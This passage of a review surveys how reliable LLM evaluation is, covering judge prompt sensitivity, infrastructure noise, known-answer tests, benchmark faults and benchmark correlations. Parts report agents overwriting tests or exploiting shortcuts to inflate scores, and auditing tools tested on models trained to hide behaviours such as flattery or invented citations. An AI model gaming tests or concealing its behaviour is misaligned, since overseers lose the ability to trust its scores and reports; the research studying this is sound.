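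*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its prompt, using 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge saw every item four times, twice under one wording and twice under another. The effect of wording was calculated as the judge's agreement with itself across wordings minus its agreement with itself under the same wording. If a judge gives the same verdict 97% of the time when nothing changes and 90% of the time after rewording, the rewording lowers its agreement by 7 points.

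Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the study's threshold for practical importance. The largest loss, about three times the next largest, was on the task of rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Model size did not predict stability within a family of models.

The subtraction can make a noisy judge look stable. A judge that agrees with itself only 80% of the time has less agreement to lose, so its loss may be just 1 or 2 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results for judges whose self-agreement is below 0.90. When they ran a judge inside agent software, it appeared less sensitive to wording than the same model did through a direct connection, because its self-agreement had fallen even more than its agreement across wordings.

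Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave five judge models five wordings of each instruction and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters. Agreement was 0.89 when the wording stayed the same and averaged 0.40 across wordings in their main results. Judges were most stable when checking whether an answer followed from given evidence (0.69) and least stable when rating the overall quality of a dialogue (0.26).

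Ten people who rated 650 items under the same wordings reached a kappa of 0.80. This kappa may be too high, because Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings was 0.63 and the two coefficients are usually close. Even 0.63 would be well above the judges' average.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate the judge's behaviour from the quality of the answers with the kind of exam model that Hofmann and colleagues used for adaptive testing. In the model, the answers take the place of students, and their quality stays the same however the judge's prompt is worded. The prompt wordings take the place of exam questions, and how good an answer must be to reach each rating depends on the wording.

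The first phase tests the judge's consistency without using human ratings. The researchers add typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms to the judge's prompt. For each version, they calculate how much the estimated quality varies among answers with the same rating. The coefficient of variation of this spread across versions (its standard deviation divided by its average) should be below 0.10. Reliability should also be above 0.70, meaning that more than 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflects real differences between answers. Judges that pass go on to the second phase, which compares the range and distribution of their quality estimates with those from human ratings.

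None of the seven judges met both thresholds on every criterion. On news summaries, GPT-4o-mini's coefficient of variation was 0.04 for relevance but 0.92 for factual consistency, so a judge can be stable on one criterion and unstable on another in the same prompt. On generated images, every judge failed the 0.10 threshold, although their reliability was high (0.80 to 0.96). Their image ratings had almost no correlation with people's, so the high reliability did not show that they measured what people meant by quality.

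The first-phase threshold can miss a shift that affects all ratings equally. If a rewording lowered every rating by one point, the same answers would still share a rating, so the coefficient would be zero. A team that reports average scores should therefore also check whether the average changes.

### Rewordings that change the question

Some of this variation may not be error, because a small change in wording can change the question, and different questions can have different correct answers. In an example from Subasic and colleagues, one version of an instruction asks whether a reply is "understandable", while another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy reply could deserve a yes to the first and a no to the second. When Subasic and colleagues asked people whether pairs of their instructions required the same task, the average rating was 76 out of 100, which is high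 but leaves room for real differences in meaning.

Messing's MMLU study excluded a prompt that didn't include the instruction to answer with a letter. As a result, many replies to that prompt were cut off before they reached an answer. Keeping the prompt and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. An early version of *JudgeSense* had a similar mistake in one template, which reversed the meaning of yes and no and inflated the measured disagreement for every judge.

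Messing accepts a rewording only if it keeps the task or rubric, the content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method the same. Choi and colleagues are stricter and treat a full rephrasing as a new instrument that needs its own tests. These limits avoid mistaking a new question for noise, but they leave out most of the variation between teams that write their own prompts for the same purpose. Testing with five synonyms is mild, and a judge that passes may still give different results to another team.

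Automated checks can catch reversed answers and changed formats, but Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't establish whether two instructions require the same judgement. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends settling the rubric first, then having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before collecting data.

If the experts disagree, the rubric is probably too vague, and averaging over wordings would hide that. Suppose the medical team's judge labels 10% of answers unsafe when "unsafe" means "contradicts medical guidelines" and 4% when it means "could injure a patient". The average, 7%, is not the rate of either problem. The team should report both numbers or decide which one it needs.

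### Computing resources and scaffolds

Coding agents install programs, run tests and try again, so their scores also depend on the computer they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Their system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

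They then ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement (p < 0.01), which is larger than the gap between many adjacent entries on a leaderboard.

Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended level cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't change significantly (p = 0.40), because most of the agents that had crashed were failing anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Agents could now succeed with methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard packages, which uses up the memory under a strict limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs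 far less memory.

The objection about rewordings therefore also applies to hardware. Raising the resource limit to about three times the recommended level mostly removes faults in the test. Raising it further changes which approaches can work, so the benchmark measures something slightly different. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, scores were only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

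Scores also vary with the scaffold. Messing reanalysed 22,198 Terminal-Bench 2.0 attempts by 17 models under six scaffolds. The published error bars, which cover only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also included variation between tasks and between scaffolds, none of the pairs remained separate. A claim that one model is generally better at such tasks should account for both. A company that will use only one scaffold can leave out the variation between scaffolds, just as the medical team can treat its two judges as fixed.

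Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, adopted Anthropic's approach. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that did not affect the results, including eight hours for every task. In their version numbering, a change in the first number means testers must rerun the models, a change in the second means they only need to regrade stored results, and a change in the third means old scores remain valid. The update from 3.0 changed the resources, removed 8 tasks and fixed 19 others, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

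## Feeding the pipeline cases whose correct score is known

A known-answer test can show whether a score is right, because the team fixes the correct result in advance. Changing the judge or the software can show that a score is unstable, but not which result is right. If a chatbot sends every patient a blank reply, it should get the lowest possible helpfulness score. If someone multiplies the dose in a good answer by a hundred, the score should fall. If the team secretly instructs a chatbot to flatter patients, a test for flattery should detect the difference. Translation researchers use sentinel metrics to check meta-metrics in the same way.

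Failing a case whose correct score is known is strong evidence against a pipeline, because a scorer that rewards blank replies will probably misjudge real ones too. Passing is weaker evidence that the pipeline works, since planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

### Constant answers

In the benchmark R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main metric is F1 for the "unsafe" label, which combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds).

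Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, worked out what a model would score by answering "unsafe" every time. It would find every unsafe record, so its recall would be 1. Its precision would equal p, the share of records that really are unsafe, which is 52.7%. Therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2p}{1 + p} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} = 0.690$$

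Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could somewhat distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging the share of unsafe records that a model labels correctly and the share of safe records that it labels correctly. Always answering "unsafe" scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

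The choice of metric also changes how real models compare. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records and about 55% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B called nearly everything unsafe and recognised only 4% of the safe records, but its error rates also imply an F1 of about 0.70. Their balanced accuracies differ much more, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama.

A constant answer's score depends on the mix of cases. A judge that always answers "unsafe" would have an F1 of 0.18 if 10% of records were unsafe, and 0.95 if 90% were. For the medical team, whose chatbot gives unsafe advice 10% of the time, plain accuracy is more misleading than F1, because a judge that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time. A score is therefore easier to interpret next to the best constant answer's score on the same data. Balanced accuracy isn't always the right replacement, because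 it weights the two error rates equally, and a hospital may care much more about missed dangers than false alarms. Reporting both error rates lets readers apply their own weights.

Wang, Han and colleagues point out that the weakness of F1 was already known. It is separate from R-Judge's disagreement with other safety benchmarks, which they also studied.

### Agents that do nothing

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents by having an LLM play the customer. At the end of the conversation, a program compares the company's database with the correct final state. Some customers want something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct final state is then an unchanged database, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing.

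Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks were of this kind. An agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks, while a GPT-4o agent scored 35%. In another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the program checked the reply for certain text, so an agent could pass by printing the entire database.

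The researchers describe this as overestimating performance by 38%, but 38% is the do-nothing agent's score, not the error in GPT-4o's score. An agent that reads the ticket rules and correctly refuses a request deserves credit. Reporting the possible and impossible tasks separately would show how much of a score could come from inaction.

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on such problems. It covers whether an agent needs the intended skill to complete a task, whether the success check passes only completed tasks, and whether the benchmark's developers report its weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with the tasks in seven, the success checks in seven and the reporting in all ten. They also used it to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The table shows some of the faults they found.

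| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software) | Agents could overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | An LLM judge accepted empty replies on tasks without an answer, and text matching ignored irrelevant additions | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
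| CVE-Bench | A command in a log counted as a successful attack even if it had never run | 32.5 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

A do-nothing agent would not have revealed the OSWorld fault, because it can only expose scores that are too high. Exposing scores that are too low takes a reference solution that should pass every task, which the checklist also recommends. The 28-point figure is probably an upper limit. The 13 broken tasks were 28% of the 46, so the agent would have lost that much only if it would otherwise have passed all 13.

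Results that look too good are another clue. During trial runs of CVE-Bench, agents kept succeeding at one type of attack, which required making a web application contact a forbidden server. The agents could contact the server themselves, and closing this shortcut lowered their success rate by 10%.

LLM judges have failed this kind of test too. In 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* reported that a fixed reply, unrelated to any of the questions, could get top scores on three popular benchmarks.

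### One serious error in a good answer

Few medical answers are blank, so the team also needs to know whether its judge detects a single dangerous sentence in an otherwise good answer. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three benchmarks that use a list of criteria (a rubric): HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench.

The researchers took answers by OpenAI's o3 and had another model, which did not see the rubric, insert one error into each. They used 13 types of error, including wrong doses, invented studies and treatments unsafe for the patient. A program checked that nothing else had changed, and an LLM checked that the error could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that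 the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

On all three benchmarks, the original and the damaged answer most often got the same score. The researchers measured the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, counting a tie as half. A rubric that always detected the damage would get 1, and one that never did would get 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, so the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, perhaps because it has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench.

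A rubric lists what its writers expected to matter. An answer can satisfy a criterion such as "recommends paracetamol" even if the dose is a hundred times too high. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the clinicians strongly agreed that these errors mattered. Using a different grader didn't change the overall pattern.

Some ties may be correct, because the reviewers considered about a fifth of the errors unimportant to the patient's care. The original answers may also have contained errors. Neither seems enough to explain such a weak result, especially for doses.

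Farrow and colleagues then used web searches to check the claims in 380 pairs that had tied. The searches flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs, but they also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. The researchers don't know how many of those flags were right. A checker that flags everything will find every planted fault, so any test with planted faults also needs undamaged cases.

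### Using damaged texts to rank metrics

Damaged texts can also replace human ratings when researchers want to know which of several metrics is best. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested this in three steps:

1. An LLM rewrites reference texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase (0) to severe invention (5).
2. Each metric scores the rewritten texts. The researchers calculate the Spearman correlation between its scores and the damage levels, reversed so that less damage counts as better. A good metric should have a high correlation.
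3. They rank the metrics by this correlation and compare the ranking with one based on human ratings of real outputs. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which they call the meta-correlation, shows how well damaged texts can stand in for people.

They used seven metrics, including BLEU, chrF and COMET, each with several settings. The table shows some of the meta-correlations for two of the three LLMs that wrote the damaged texts, using only the results where the prompt included examples of damage.

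| Task | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen 3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in Czech | 0.895 | 0.871 |
| Answering questions in Ukrainian | 0.716 | 0.684 |
| Answering reading questions in English | 0.302 | 0.726 |
| Summarising English news | 0.473 | 0.833 |
| Translating Czech to Ukrainian | 0.945 | 0.918 |
| Translating English to Czech | 0.276 | 0.325 |
| Translating English to Icelandic | 0.299 | 0.370 |

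The method works well for questions in Czech, and rewording the prompt hardly changed that result. The high values for Czech-to-Ukrainian translation are partly an artefact of including metrics that are obviously poor. The standard version of ROUGE, for example, discards Cyrillic letters, so it ranks near the bottom on Ukrainian text whether metrics are compared with human judgments or with damage levels. A few metrics like this make the two rankings look more alike, just as the bad translation system inflates a correlation.

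Results for the other translation pairs are poor. Eigler and colleagues suggest that systems translating into Czech are all too good to rank easily, and that less common languages should be easier, but the values for Icelandic are hardly better. Another possible reason is that a severe invention is much easier to detect than small differences between two competent translations.

For summaries and English reading questions, the result depends heavily on which LLM degraded them. A team without human ratings couldn't tell whether it had chosen a suitable LLM, so it would still need to collect some, as the researchers acknowledge.

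### Models with a planted behaviour

Safety researchers also use known-answer tests to check tools that search for bad behaviour in models. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a behaviour the user describes. LLMs write scenarios, play the person talking to the model, and score each conversation from 1 to 10. The model counts as having shown the behaviour if the conversation scores at least 7.

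Nobody knows how often an ordinary model behaves in these ways, so the researchers created models with known quirks. For each of ten quirks, they compared a Claude model instructed to show it with the same model without the instruction. The LLMs that ran and judged the conversations could not see the instruction. With 50 conversations per model, repeated three times, Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks.

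The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, so Bloom was probably right and the supposedly known answer was wrong.

A tool can separate two versions of a model and still report inaccurate rates. If it reported flattery in 30% of one version's conversations and 80% of the other's, it would pass even if the true rates were 5% and 50%. The researchers therefore scored 40 transcripts by hand. The Spearman correlation with their scores was 0.86 when Claude Opus 4.1 was the judge and 0.75 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. With only 40 transcripts, the first figure has a 95% interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.93. Both figures may also be too high, because the researchers had refined the judge's prompt by studying these two models' mistakes.

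The score also depends on which LLM plays the user. One quirk made a model increasingly enthusiastic as the conversation went on. When GPT-5 played the user, the quirk raised the average score by about 1 point, compared with about 6 points for the other LLMs tested.

Users have to tell Bloom what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) sets the harder task of finding a behaviour without being given a description of it. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model, then makes ten guesses, and the investigation succeeds if any guess is right.

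With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generates many varied texts for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Transcripts from Petri, another Anthropic tool for exploring how models behave, lowered it to 30.9%, but the effect varied by behaviour. With Petri, the investigator more often detected models that give in to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but it less often detected models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60). It tended to follow up whatever Petri had found instead of exploring on its own.

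Ten guesses is generous, because some behaviours, such as flattery, are obvious guesses for any chatbot. The success rates would be more informative alongside a baseline from an investigator that guesses without talking to the model.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects whether a tool finds it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it, and used two methods to stop them confessing. Across the same 14 behaviours, the tools' average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training data and method and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

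Part of this gap could arise because some training methods produce a stronger behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) largely controlled for this by training small models until they showed a harmless quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internal activity still produced very different results depending on the training method. One tool identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's outputs. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training is an unlikely cause.

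Planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with planted decision rules and found that their conversation quality was 85.7% of the original model's. Retraining them with a different method recovered much of the loss. The researchers also used medical questions to train demographic biases into Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model. One such bias was a tendency to recommend lower doses for Asian patients. Among models with this bias, those with better medical knowledge showed more signs of it when a tool examined their internal activity (a correlation of 0.49). Among models biased towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, those with better conversation quality showed fewer signs (−0.40). Because the correlation was positive for one bias and negative for the other, a team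 can't assume that damaged models make detection too easy.

A natural behaviour may be harder to find than a planted one, because it can develop gradually from much more varied training data. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed the quirk into a model's original training, it was often harder to detect. But natural behaviours may also be easier to find, because most models aren't trained to hide their behaviour, whereas those in *AuditBench* were. Detection rates for planted behaviours are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for predicting how many real problems a tool will miss, and even the comparison requires models trained in several ways.

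For simple errors, researchers can directly measure how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared planted arithmetic errors with 100 solutions in which a model had made its own mistakes. For each solution, a program generated 10,000 planted errors at the point of the mistake, and nearly all of the natural mistakes appeared among them. But training on the planted errors did not teach models to correct themselves, so errors that look the same may still not be interchangeable. Medical errors are much more varied, and Farrow and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors are less representative than natural ones. They could collect mistakes that physicians have found in real answers and check whether their judge detects them as often as planted mistakes of the same type.

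Real incidents can also supply known cases. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an automated auditor, built on Petri, that tried to reproduce four behaviours from an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. One behaviour took far more attempts than the others, so a short audit could have missed it. The auditor also had a description of each behaviour, which nobody has before a new kind of incident.

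*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used naturally occurring defects to test how well LLMs find errors in benchmarks. The best single model found 13 of 24 documented defects in BIXBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis, and five models together found 20. People had already noticed these defects, however, and those still hidden may be harder to find.

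## How far metrics and capability benchmarks correlate, and what that shows

A known-answer test examines one pipeline at a time. Researchers can also give the same models several tests and check whether the tests rank them alike. If chatbots rank in almost the same order on the medical team's questions as on a general knowledge exam, the team's test may add little information. But a high correlation can also result from the choice of models, and two tests that correlate strongly can still lead to different decisions.

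### From a table of scores to a few factors

The analysis starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns, which gives 66 correlations for twelve benchmarks.

Principal component analysis summarises these correlations. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, and each later component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. Suppose scores in mathematics and coding correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.3 with scores in writing. The first component combines all three and accounts for 66% of the variance. The second mostly contrasts writing with the other two and accounts for 27%. The third is the difference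 between mathematics and coding, and accounts for the remaining 7%.

If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component is simply their average, up to a constant, and

$$\text{first component's share of the variance} = \frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

If every pair among twelve benchmarks has a correlation of 0.79, the first principal component explains (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12 = 81% of the variance in standardized scores. A paper that reports both a high average correlation and a dominant first component is therefore reporting nearly the same result twice.

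Factor analysis is a related method that splits each benchmark's variation into a part it shares with other benchmarks and a part of its own:

$$\text{score} = \text{loadings} \times \text{factors} + \text{benchmark's own variation}$$

A loading is how strongly a benchmark depends on a factor. Each benchmark also has variation of its own, which includes noise and the effects of quirks such as its answer format. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal component analysis does not model this variation separately, so it ends up in the components.

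A general factor accounts for most of what the benchmarks share. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component of a set of human cognitive tests typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance, and that the first component of AI benchmarks often explains more. Several separate abilities would produce the same pattern if developers improved them all at the same time, so this doesn't prove that models have a single underlying ability.

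### Do benchmarks based on paid work measure something different?

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines this question using July 2026 data from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. The study covers twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks are "economic": GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench 2.1, and two successors to τ-bench. The other eight cover areas such as science, general knowledge and instruction following. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

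Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average rank correlation was 0.79. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, close to the 81% the formula gives.

To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues of the real table with those of random tables of the same size. An eigenvalue is the amount of variance a component accounts for, where each benchmark contributes 1. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random tables rarely exceed. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor and concluded that the economic benchmarks don't form a separate factor.

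When Zhu extracted three factors anyway and adjusted for release date, all four economic benchmarks loaded most strongly on the same factor. But a test of broad knowledge loaded on it more strongly than either successor to τ-bench did, so it is doubtful that the factor is specifically economic.

Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven benchmarks, using either their simple average or three factors. Zhu fitted the formulas on four fifths of the configurations and measured the error on the rest. With ridge regression, a linear method that limits overfitting, the average explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth.

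The two results are compatible because parallel analysis only detects large factors. The first component accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, leaving 2.47, so a second component would have needed 64% of the remainder to reach the threshold of 1.57. Much smaller factors can still improve a prediction, because using three factors lets the formula give more weight to the benchmarks that most resemble the hidden one, whereas a simple average weights all eleven equally.

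Predictions of the other eight benchmarks improved slightly more, by an average of 0.048, so the improvement doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special. Each hidden economic benchmark also had closely related benchmarks among the remaining eleven, such as a harder Terminal-Bench test. Zhu notes that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a stricter test.

Using three factors instead of the average also increased the error of methods based on decision trees, which sort models by a series of yes-or-no questions about their scores. The squared error rose by 0.23 for random forests and by 0.18 for gradient boosting. Zhu points out that both were already less accurate than ridge regression, and 96 configurations are few for such flexible methods.

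The form of the factors may also be part of the reason. The first of the three factors explained only 11% of the hidden scores by itself, so information about general ability was probably spread across all three. A linear method can add them up, while a tree has to approximate the sum in steps. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that one index is enough, but it makes the 0.037 figure less certain.

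### Removing the effects of model size and release date

Two benchmarks can correlate just because newer models do better on both. Suppose that, among models from the same year, scores on the two benchmarks are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the average score on each rises by 20 points a year, the correlation across equal numbers of models from three successive years is 0.73.

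Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks it tracks. It warns that a wide span of release dates raises such figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Desai and colleagues studied 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label correlated no more strongly than those with different labels.

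Researchers can estimate how much of the correlation comes from model size or release date by predicting each benchmark score from one of these variables, subtracting the prediction and analysing what is left. Kearns did this for size, measured by parameter count, using 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of mostly reasoning problems. Zhu used release date because developers rarely publish the size of leading models.

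| Study | Models | Effect removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | Model size | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Zhu, all configurations | 96 | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, one row per model | 89 | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 90.2% | 66.1% |

Much of the common pattern remains in every row. The middle result, a fall of 14.9 points, is uncertain because its 95% interval runs from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3 points.

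Kearns argues that the general factor is an illusion that merely stands in for model size, but the evidence reflects a change in how the scores were scaled, not the effect of size. One factor held 72% of the common variance in Kearns's first analysis, and the largest held only 41% in a second analysis that included model size. The second analysis also converted the scores to a scale that allows for guessing and for the limits at 0% and 100%. With that conversion alone, the largest factor already held 41%.

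In Zhu's data, a similar conversion instead raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. These shares depend heavily on technical choices, so average correlations are easier to compare between studies.

Krakauer compared separate periods instead of subtracting a trend. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% for models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialised. But the later period included only four models, and with random scores for four models on four tests, the first component would explain around 60% of the variance. The lower figure may therefore reflect the small number of models more than specialisation.

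Removing the effect of date also removes real progress, as Zhu acknowledges, so whether to do it depends on what the correlation is used for. Someone tracking AI progress over five years wants the common trend, while a hospital choosing between this year's chatbots needs to know whether two tests agree on those chatbots.

### Counting independent signals

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, summarise how much benchmarks overlap with a single number, the effective dimensionality. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the components, it is

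$$\text{effective dimensionality} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}$$

The result is 1 if one component holds all the variance and k if k components share it equally. It is 1.9 in the example with mathematics, coding and writing. Sha and Zhao found 1.7 for the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 open models.

Sha and Zhao describe the leaderboard as having roughly two effective axes, but they warn against reading the number as a count of abilities. Six benchmarks that all correlate at 0.72 would give the same 1.7, and a single general factor plus some variation specific to each benchmark could produce those correlations.

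The danger is greatest when the analysis uses single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. BigCodeBench, a programming test with 1,140 tasks, had an effective dimensionality of 29, but only 8 components were larger than chance would explain. When the researchers repeatedly split the models in half, only the first component was clearly the same in both halves.

The measure is more useful for finding overlap. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but scores on different subjects correlated at 0.95 on average. Its total score correlated at 0.96 with BIG-Bench Hard, and removing MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02.

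But removing MMLU-Pro dropped the leading model to fourth place and moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places. Even at a correlation of 0.96, predicting one score from the other leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28 standard deviations, which matters when thousands of models have similar scores. Averaging six benchmarks equally gives double weight to whatever two of them share. When Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random sets of weights, a different model came first in 38% of them.

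### How the choice of models changes the correlation

In the translation example, one bad system widened the range of quality and so inflated the correlation. Comparing only models of similar quality lowers it. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 across all models, with the same scatter at every level. Among models whose scores on the first benchmark have only a quarter of the standard deviation, the correlation would be about 0.46.

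Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, examined more than 40 benchmarks and found lower correlations between them for models ranked next to one another than for the same number of models chosen at random. The results were also unstable when few models were included. For MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, Kendall's correlation ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models. A developer who tries several sets of models could therefore report a correlation near either end of that range.

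The correlation also depends on which benchmark is used for comparison. AlpacaEval 2.0 correlated at 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but at 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are meant to measure the general quality of a chatbot. Pearson correlations were about 0.2 higher than Kendall correlations for the same data, so a cut-off such as 0.8 is much easier to pass with Pearson.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, combining several comparison benchmarks, and reporting the correlation separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. Using more models, a combined comparison benchmark and a standard way of judging the result reduced the standard deviation of their results from 0.31 to 0.10. Their rule for judging the result is less convincing. They count a benchmark as agreeing with the others unless its correlation is more than one standard deviation below the average.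 If correlations follow a normal distribution, about 84% of benchmarks will pass no matter how low the average is.

Choosing different models can even reverse the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks. In Sha and Zhao's data, the mathematics benchmark MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR had a correlation of 0.50 across all 4,576 models. Among 188 models with more detailed published results, many of them well known, the correlation was −0.64, and adjusting for model size barely changed it.

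Sha and Zhao suggest that selection or differences in training may explain this. Selection alone could be enough, because if models become well known by doing well on either test, the well-known models that are weak on one will tend to be strong on the other, even if the two skills are unrelated among models in general.

### Metrics with the same purpose that disagree

Metrics meant to measure the same thing can correlate far less than benchmarks meant to measure different things. One example comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. A common metric is faithfulness, or how closely the answer follows the documents.

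In *A Meta-Analysis of Evaluation Framework Reliability and Cross-Domain Generalization*, Neloy and Islam (2026) applied 20 evaluation frameworks to the same 200 samples, each consisting of a question, documents and an answer. Correlations between frameworks ranged from −0.28 to 0.90, with a median of 0.21. At the median, one framework's scores explain about 4% of the variance in another's.

The frameworks fell into three groups. The average correlation within each group was 0.55 for frameworks that use LLM judges, 0.63 for a mixed group, and only 0.01 for the other five, which include BERTScore. When Neloy and Islam looked for a consensus across the groups, 92.5% of the samples were contested.

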